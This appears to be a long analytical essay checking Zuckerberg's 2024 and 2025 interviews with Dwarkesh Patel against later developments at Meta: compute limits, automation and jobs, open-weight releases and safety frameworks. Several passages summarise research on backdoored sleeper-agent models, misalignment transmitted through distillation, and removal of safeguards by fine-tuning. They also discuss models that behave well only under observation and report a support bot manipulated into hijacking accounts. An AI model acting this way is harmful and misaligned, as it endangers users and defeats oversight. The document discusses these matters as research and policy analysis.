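Zuckerberg gave much the same reasons in 2024 and 2025 for expecting slower progress. In 2024 he said that a large data centre drew 50 to 150 megawatts and that nobody had yet built one of a gigawatt, about the output of a sizeable nuclear power plant. New power plants and transmission lines would take many years, largely because of regulation. In 2025 he described the steps in more detail, saying, "Solve one bottleneck, you get another bottleneck." Nvidia has to get each new generation of chips working reliably, and then someone has to design the network, put up the building,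 obtain permits and find the energy.

In 2024 Zuckerberg had expected energy to run short before money did. Meta planned to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), and its free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter.

These limits make an overnight explosion hard to believe, but they matter less for progress inside existing data centres. If AI researchers found a way to train the same model with half the computation, it would be like doubling the number of chips without needing a permit. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes a modest step of this kind, an agent that writes low-level code to make AI models run more efficiently on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Meta itself.

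Zuckerberg's other bottleneck was the time users take to learn what an assistant can do, and the time the assistant takes to build up a memory of them. That would slow the spread of a product, but it wouldn't do much to slow a laboratory whose agents work for its own researchers. The laboratory's pace would depend on whether its research is limited by ideas and labour, which AI can supply, or by the means to test those ideas.

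### Meta's ads experiments

Zuckerberg's best evidence that testing is the problem came from Meta's advertising business. Some years earlier, a team had tried to automate experiments on ad ranking, the system that chooses which ads each person sees. The software was meant to study every experiment in the company's history and propose new ones. But the ads team already had more good ideas than it could test. Each test uses computing power and needs hundreds of thousands or millions of people to give a statistically significant result, so Meta can run only a limited number of tests, even with three and a half billion users.

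Zuckerberg concluded that the AI would not be even "marginally useful" until its average idea was better than "all the things above the line", meaning everything the team's best people had got into testing.

That bar is too high, because an idea from an AI only has to beat the weakest idea that would otherwise get a test. Suppose Meta has room for three tests, and its engineers' best ideas have expected gains of 10, 6 and 2. An AI's idea with an expected gain of 3 is worse than the first two, but testing it instead of the third raises the total expected gain from 18 to 19.

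The average quality of the AI's ideas also matters little if Meta can pick out the good ones beforehand. A thousand proposals would then be worth having even if only ten were excellent. Testing also favours risky ideas, because a company can drop the failures. Suppose an idea has a one in four chance of gaining 12 and otherwise loses 2. Launching it untested is worth 1.5 on average. With a reliable test, Meta would launch it only if the test went well, which raises the average to 3 before counting the cost of the test.

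Zuckerberg was still right that more ideas of the usual quality add little when tests are scarce, but the ads business was also short of engineers' time. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) identifies "manual, sequential" experimentation as the bottleneck, with each cycle taking engineers days to weeks. The agent designs experiments, runs them and analyses the results. In its first production use, three engineers improved eight models, according to daily.dev's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)*. Each model had previously needed two engineers, so three people did the work of 16. These are Meta's own figures, but they suggest that AI can help a great deal by doing the labour, even if its ideas are no better than people's.

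AI research is short of both labour and tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's models.

AI is less good at judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and had them choose the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test that November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. A laboratory whose AI produces proposals faster than anyone can sort them would be in much the same position as Meta's ads team.

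Forecasters disagree about how long such limits will last. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters all said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Patel wrote in November 2026 that he expected AI to match those researchers within a couple of years. In a debate Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

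Zuckerberg was vaguer. While discussing the ads experiments with Patel, he asked whether AI's hypotheses would be better than any group of people's in "five or 10 years", and said, "I don't know, maybe." In July 2026 he told Meta's staff that agents' progress over the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. He still expected benefits within three to six months.

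### Customer support and the case for more jobs

Zuckerberg told Patel that AI would lead to "more demand for people doing work, not less", at least for the foreseeable future. His example was customer support. Meta had never seriously considered offering users phone support, because staffing the lines for almost three and a half billion people might cost $10 billion or $20 billion a year. If AI handled 90% of the calls, staffing the rest would cost $1 billion to $2 billion. Meta might then offer the service, and since it had no such call centre, it would "probably" hire more support staff.

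The arithmetic works. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, gives Meta's annual revenue as $228 billion, so the bill would fall from 4–9% of revenue to under 1%, leaving aside the cost of running the AI. But the example depends on having no one answering calls to begin with. If a bank already employs 1,000 people to answer calls and AI takes over 90% of them, the bank needs only 100 people for the same number of calls. To keep all 1,000, it would need ten times as many calls, or five times as many if the calls left for people were harder and took twice as long. Some customers who now give up on hold would call, but few have ten times as many problems to report.

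Zuckerberg generalised from the example, saying that technology which takes away 90% of the work usually "leads you to want more people, not less". This happened in weaving. The economist James Bessen found that machines eliminated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in the nineteenth century, yet the number of American weavers grew because people bought so much more cloth once it was cheap. In farming, as Zuckerberg had described a few minutes earlier, the share of the workforce shrank as productivity rose, because people can eat only so much. Whether automation adds jobs in an occupation depends on how much more of its product people want when the price falls.

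Even in Zuckerberg's example, the new jobs might not last. He said in ten years AI might be able to handle every support call, and then Meta would no longer need the support staff it had hired.

He also said, correctly, that there were more truck-driving jobs than when people began talking about self-driving cars 20 years earlier. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.6 million drivers of heavy trucks in 2005 and just over 2 million in 2024. But almost no trucks drove themselves in those years. Aurora, an American company, announced its first regular driverless deliveries on 1 May 2025, two days after the interview came out. People predicted the job losses too early, but the figures aren't evidence of what happens to drivers once the technology works.

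### Meta's workforce and what its engineers produced

Meta did introduce an AI support bot. In June 2026 hackers used it to get into prominent Instagram accounts, including the Obama White House's dormant page. According to Gergely, they only had to ask the bot to change an account's email address. Meta doesn't publish the size of its support staff, so there is no direct way to check whether it grew.

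Meta's workforce grew from about 74,000 at the end of 2024 to about 79,000 a year later. In May 2026 the company cut about 8,000 jobs. The Next Web reported that Meta's count of 75,472 at the end of June still included most of the people who were leaving, so about 67,500 people were staying. That was roughly 9,000 fewer than Meta had at the time of the interview.

Meta had considered much deeper cuts. A Reuters investigation, summarised by The Next Web, found that in January 2026 Zuckerberg and his senior managers drew up a plan to shrink many teams by as much as 60% and hand the work to AI agents. Teams of 10 to 20 people would become "pods" of three to five. Zuckerberg called off the second of two planned rounds of cuts the night before the first began. Meta said that the 60% figure came from scenarios for certain teams, and that it never meant to cut the whole company that deeply.

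It is hard to say how many of the 8,000 jobs AI replaced, because Meta moved another 7,000 people into AI roles in the same week and was also looking for savings while spending heavily on data centres. But the plan shows that Meta's managers expected AI to let them do the company's existing work with fewer people, which Zuckerberg's example of a new phone service did not suggest.

The agents did increase the amount of code. In June, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features had risen 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose 40%. Meta had already told investors that output per engineer had risen 30%, a more favourable measure, according to Calf Kicker's *Meta’s Zuckerberg*. On a later earnings call Zuckerberg said AI was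 speeding up development, but Channel Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Is Accelerating Software Development at Meta* noted that the company didn't quantify the gains.

Other programmers show a similar gap between code and finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

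*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. These results are more encouraging about quality than Meta's incident figures. But the developers knew their employer wanted more output, and they could have proposed more changes by making each one smaller.

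### Young workers

The clearest signs of job losses are among people starting their careers. In August 2026, Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their study of American payroll records a year earlier had found a relative decline of 13%. The newer paper's title nevertheless begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

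The Banque de France found something similar in *Generative AI* (2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, with no discernible fall in total employment. Employers can respond to AI by not replacing people who leave, so newcomers would feel the effect first. AI may not be the whole explanation, since software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose.

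So far this fits Zuckerberg's view that AI would not bring a general loss of work, but his case for optimism did not address who would be shut out. By August 2026 he had qualified that optimism, writing that "company sizes may shrink" in an essay where he predicted plenty of jobs overall.

### Entertainment, advertising and paid AI

In the long run, Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time working and more on culture and entertainment, continuing a shift that began when most people stopped farming. He expected AI to help cure diseases and advance science, but guessed that much of what people made with it would be cultural, and that the world would get "a lot funnier, weirder, and quirkier". He thought social media feeds would fill with videos that users could talk to or step into like a game.

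Zuckerberg planned to keep Meta's basic AI free and fund it with advertising, as he did with Facebook. People who wanted "arbitrary amounts of compute" would pay for a premium service. He compared this with Netflix, whose programmes cost more to make than advertising alone could cover. He thought customers at the top end might pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for a large team of software agents.

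In the third quarter of 2026, advertising still brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion in revenue. That is about $17 for each of its 3.64 billion daily users, or less than $6 a month, though Meta earns much more from each American user than from most others. An agent that works around the clock can easily use more computing power than $6 a month would buy.

Meta's agent Muse is therefore a harder test of the plan than a chatbot. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in its first month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg told investors that he wanted Muse to use computing ten times more efficiently within a year, and that it could be highly profitable within several years.

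## Openness and risk in 2024, in 2025 and since

Because Meta made its money from advertising, it could give Llama away without losing sales. Zuckerberg also thought open models made the world safer, and in April 2024 he and Patel discussed at length whether that was true. When they returned to open source a year later, they talked mostly about licences, competitors and China.

### When Zuckerberg would keep a model closed

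In 2024 Zuckerberg said he was "very pro open source" but had not committed to releasing everything. Meta would keep a model closed if it became capable of something qualitatively new and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. When Patel asked for an example, Zuckerberg said that whether Meta could mitigate the harm mattered more than how a model might misbehave. He compared this with social media, where Meta had sorted harmful behaviour into 18 or 19 categories and built AI systems to catch it.

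On Facebook, though, Meta runs those systems itself and can change them at any time. An open-weight model's main protection is the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who downloads the model can undo that with more training. Patel raised this problem, imagining a model that could look at a Petri dish and explain why a smallpox sample hadn't grown. "That's true," Zuckerberg said. He expected most people to use a model as released, but some to act in bad faith and "try to strip out all the bad stuff". If so, Meta would have to apply his test to the model without its safeguards.

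His main reply was that concentrated AI could be as dangerous as widespread AI. He said he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having a far stronger system than everyone else. A hacker who travelled back a year or two with knowledge of every security hole found since could break into almost anything, and a very intelligent AI might give its owner a similar advantage. Open-source software helps because many people look for flaws, and banks, hospitals and governments can all install the fixes.

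Patel said he would prefer that future if it worked, but asked what would happen if bioweapons weren't like software. A company can often patch a program within days, but a vaccine must be tested and manufactured before millions of people can get it. Zuckerberg admitted he wasn't sure everything was like software security. He suggested leaving certain knowledge out of a model's training, and said a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if nobody else had AI to balance theirs.

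The first suggestion has since worked fairly well. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did not regain the knowledge during 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore it. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and a larger model might work out more of what was missing.

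Zuckerberg also said he would release models only if doing so helped Meta. Asked whether he would release one that had cost $10 billion, he said, "As long as it's helping us then yeah." Meta had saved billions by publishing its server designs, because suppliers standardised on them and prices fell. If outsiders found a way to run Llama 10% more cheaply, Meta could save billions again. The decision would be "trickier", he said, if the model became "more of the product itself", because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity.

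### The licence and the fear of another Android

In 2025 Patel asked whether Llama's licence was too onerous. DeepSeek used the MIT licence, which permits almost anything. Meta required developers to display "Built with Llama" and to begin the name of any model they trained with Llama with the word "Llama". Companies with more than 700 million users had to ask permission. Zuckerberg said the complaints came from "open-source purists" rather than from companies. He said that Meta had spent billions on the models, and that if Microsoft, Amazon or Google wanted to sell them, they should at least talk to Meta first. In 2024 he had said more specifically that Meta should get a share of the revenue.

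The 700 million rule applied only to companies that were over the limit when Meta released the model, so a start-up that grew past it afterwards did not have to ask for permission. Companies already over the limit needed Meta's permission, which it could refuse for any reason. Meta also granted no rights to Llama 4's multimodal models to companies based in the European Union. Scout and Maverick are both multimodal, so the licence stopped European developers from using them, something Zuckerberg said Meta was "generally not trying" to do.

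Patel then asked why Meta needed its own models if other good open ones existed. Zuckerberg answered that Meta had to build its own to choose the size and speed its products needed. He also doubted that other companies would stay open without pressure from Meta. He said Google's Android began as an open system and had "gotten more and more closed" once it had no open rival. He added that companies that had kept their models closed before Llama had already shown their "revealed preference" for doing so.

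Evidence on this came within months. Meta published some small and research models, such as Code World Model in September 2025, but no open-weight successor to Llama 4 until August 2026. OpenAI still published two open-weight models in August 2025, and the Chinese laboratories published many. Sixteen months may be too short to show what these developers would do if Meta stopped releasing such models permanently. By Zuckerberg's reasoning, Meta also showed a preference when it closed its best model.

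### Values and hidden flaws in Chinese models

Patel doubted that it mattered whether developers built on an American model, since they could easily switch to another. Zuckerberg replied that models "encode values and ways of thinking about the world". French testers had told Meta that an early Llama spoke good French but sounded like an American who had learned it. He said Chinese models also had certain values built in, and that changing them took more than "a light fine-tune" (a little extra training).

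Evidence for the first part came in September 2025, when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The second part is more doubtful. Two months before the interview, the search company Perplexity had released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it said would answer questions the original avoided. Perplexity had retrained the model on about 40,000 prompts, a tiny amount compared with the original training. Such retraining may remove obvious censorship but leave subtler attitudes in place, like the American tone of Llama's French.

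Zuckerberg was more worried about code. A model with ties to a foreign government might write programs with weaknesses that the country's intelligence agencies could exploit later, or might start writing such programs at some chosen moment. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) had shown that the second kind of attack was technically possible. The researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

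Nobody has shown that a Chinese company has done this. The closest finding came in November 2025 from the security firm CrowdStrike, which asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs and counted how many had serious flaws. The share was 19% for ordinary requests and 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned the difference, and suggested it might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Party's positions. If so, Zuckerberg's two worries are connected, because political training can make code less secure without anyone intending it.

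### Distilling from a model nobody trusts

Zuckerberg still wanted to use these models. A developer could distil from several at once, combining one model's skill at code with another's efficiency, and end up with something better than either. For safety, he would take answers only in domains where a computer can check them, such as mathematics and code. He would then filter the material with tools like Meta's Llama Guard, which looks for harmful content, and Code Shield, which looks for insecure code. Finally, experts would red-team the new model by trying to make it misbehave. He thought distilling ordinary language was "quite fraught", but he was "pretty confident" about reasoning in checkable domains.

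A correct answer to a sum leaves little to worry about, but a program can pass every test of whether it works and still contain a security hole, so the protection comes mainly from the filter. When Meta's researchers tested an early version of the detector behind Code Shield in 2023, it caught 79% of the insecure code. Those flaws were ordinary mistakes, and deliberately hidden ones would presumably be harder to find.

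Cloud, Le and colleagues found a less obvious problem in *Subliminal Learning*, published three months after the interview. They made a model prefer owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model began to prefer owls too. In another test, they made a model misaligned, meaning that it expressed harmful aims, and had it solve school mathematics problems. They kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked harmless. A model trained on these solutions still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions almost 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for a model trained on a normal model's solutions.

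The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting points, so it seems to only partly undermine Zuckerberg's claim that checkable problems are safe. A developer who distils DeepSeek into Llama is much less exposed than one who distils one version of DeepSeek into another. Distillation may also give some protection against sleeper agents. If the developer's prompts never contain the trigger, the teacher writes clean code and the student has no flaws to copy. Zuckerberg's method looks sound for mathematics when the models come from different families, but he was too confident about code.

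### Meta's written limits

Neither Patel nor Zuckerberg brought up bioweapons or deceptive models in 2025. When Patel asked what governments should be thinking about if AI became as powerful as both men expected, Zuckerberg talked mainly about content moderation. He said that Community Notes, in which users add context to posts, worked better than fact-checkers, and that he had deferred too much to the media and to governments.

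By then Meta had a written policy on some of what he left out. In 2024 Patel had wished that Meta would write down which capabilities would stop it from releasing a model, as other laboratories had done. Zuckerberg called this "a fair point" on existential risk, though he put more weight on everyday harms like fraud and violence. A month later, Meta and other companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such limits, and in February 2025 Meta issued its Frontier AI Framework, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said that if it could not reduce the risk, it would not release a model that significantly helped someone carry out a catastrophic attack, and would stop developing one that uniquely enabled such an attack.

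Meta replaced this policy in April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which is much more detailed and adds loss of control. This covers models that behave well only because they can tell that someone is testing or monitoring them, and Meta treats such deception as a possible route to catastrophe. In 2024 Patel had asked about a model that lied when it thought nobody would notice, and Zuckerberg had mostly talked about hallucinations and misinformation.

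The new version is weaker in one respect. For the most dangerous models, Meta changed its instruction from "stop development" to "develop with mitigations", provided catastrophic risks stay "within acceptable levels". Meta decides what is acceptable, and under the April text either its chief AI officer or a subordinate, the director of alignment and risk, approves each model for release.

### From Llama to a closed Muse

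Zuckerberg began to sound more cautious about openness three months after the second interview. In a public letter on 30 July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On an earnings call the same day, he added that few outsiders could run the largest models, so releasing them might mainly help competitors.

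Meta then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing its weights. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). But many developers had built projects on Llama, and *Life After Llama* called the change "a significant loss for the developer community". Meta was also preparing to sell businesses access to the model.

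Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a safety report on Muse Spark alongside the new framework. According to Fortune (2026), one result was that the model refused 98% of requests on a bioweapons test. That is useful evidence about a closed model, because Meta controls the only copy, but it would be much less useful for an open model, which users can train to stop refusing.

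In 2024 Zuckerberg complained to Patel about investors who assumed that Meta's openness was only a pause before it went proprietary. He compared them to Romans who, before the emperor Augustus tried to make peace last, thought of it as a short time between wars. For four months in 2026, Meta seemed to have gone proprietary, as those investors had expected.

### *The Future is for Everyone*

On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier (Futurum Group, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). The same day Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone* (Meta). He presented American open models as a way to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Fortune (2026).

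The essay expands on his 2024 argument about concentration. Zuckerberg wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He made the same argument about cybersecurity, writing that widely available AI would help people secure every system. He said companies such as Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during recent security incidents.

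A court is a poor model for an attack, because a court has a judge who hears both sides before ruling. An attacker needs to succeed only once and can choose a target that nobody has defended. Zuckerberg partly allowed for this by writing that defenders must always have more power than attackers, through more computing power and sometimes better models. He also proposed that labs give the government early versions of new models so it could secure critical systems. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on some people getting the best AI before others, which is a different policy from giving it to everyone at once.

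On biological weapons he called for "additional humility", noting that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so. He wanted governments to control dangerous materials rather than knowledge, and to approve new treatments faster. Controls on materials would still work after someone had removed a model's safeguards, and this is a fuller answer than he gave Patel in 2024. But he also wrote that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples began to emerge. Meta can't recall an open model, as it could a closed one, once thousands of people have downloaded it.

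His argument about deception is weaker still. He reasoned that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, the makers will have solved how to align AI with its users. But people can trust an agent that doesn't deserve their trust. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to a chatbot that flattered them about their conflicts. Meta's own framework covers models that behave well only while someone is watching, and people could not identify such a model from its popularity.

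Zuckerberg, who had discussed distillation as a technical problem in 2025, now defended it as a right. He wrote that anyone should be able to "learn from anything you can observe", and that the United States could not lead in open models if it restricted this. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation of their models. Zuckerberg also opposed restrictions on foreign open models, and did not repeat his earlier warning about flaws in the code they write.

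The essay's most concrete change gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker. This went further than the framework Meta had published in April, which gave the board only general oversight. However, Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can choose the directors.

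Critics objected to Zuckerberg's motives and to the choice he offered. *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a commentary on Jeremy Daly's website, called it a false choice between an elite controlling superintelligence and Meta distributing it to everyone. Governments could also require independent audits or make companies liable for harm. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* described the future in the essay as "primarily good for Meta". Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported that the essay came days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

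Others with less to gain than Meta have also supported openness. Patel said in 2024 that he would be disappointed by a future in which only some people had access to AI. That July, an agency of the US Commerce Department concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open-weight models, and recommended that the government monitor them instead. Models have become far more capable since, so that finding can't settle the matter today.

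### Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder

Meta kept its promise on 15 October 2026 by releasing Muse Spark Open. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) indicates that this is the open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta said it had given the model extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. It published detailed results that day but promised the full evaluation report "soon". The delay would matter less for a closed model, because Meta could withdraw the model if outside experts found a problem in the report.

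Meta also released software for training the model further, which makes the model more useful to honest developers. The same kind of training can remove safeguards, as Zuckerberg had conceded in 2024. Tests on versions without safeguards therefore matter most. Under its framework, Meta assesses these versions and uses the results to decide which precautions it must take before release.

The new licence has "limited commercial terms", which let many but not all developers use the model for free. Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence is much freer and has no company-size limit. The difference could matter in Europe, where the AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation rules. The European Commission does not count a licence as open source if large users need separate permission. The exemption also does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so the most capable open models benefit little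 from it under any licence.

Meta had meanwhile moved on to better models and kept them closed. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would open the weights. Meta then launched the more advanced Muse Wonder as a proprietary model. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that for security and performance reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology.

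Kitson contrasted this with Zuckerberg's warnings about competitors who keep their strongest models secret. The two positions are easier to reconcile than the contrast suggests, because a company can let the public use a model without publishing its weights. In the essay Zuckerberg called it most dangerous for laboratories to keep powerful models "for themselves", and selling access avoids that. But developers who buy access depend on Meta, which can change the price or the rules. In 2024 Zuckerberg had given this kind of dependence as a reason to prefer open models, complaining that Apple and Google could tell Meta what it was allowed to build.

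His commercial condition from 2024 explains why Meta closed Muse Spark better than his safety condition does. Meta was starting to sell access to the model, which made it more of a product, as he had said might happen. Meta did not say that Muse Spark had dangers it couldn't mitigate, and six months later it opened an improved version. Security may be a stronger reason for keeping Muse Wonder closed, but Meta has published no performance data that would let outsiders judge.

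Neither condition provided for Meta's approach by October 2026, which was to open a model about ten weeks after launch, once it had better ones to sell. A delay like this gives defenders time to use a new model before attackers can remove its safeguards. It also protects Meta's sales. Zuckerberg wrote in the essay that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable".
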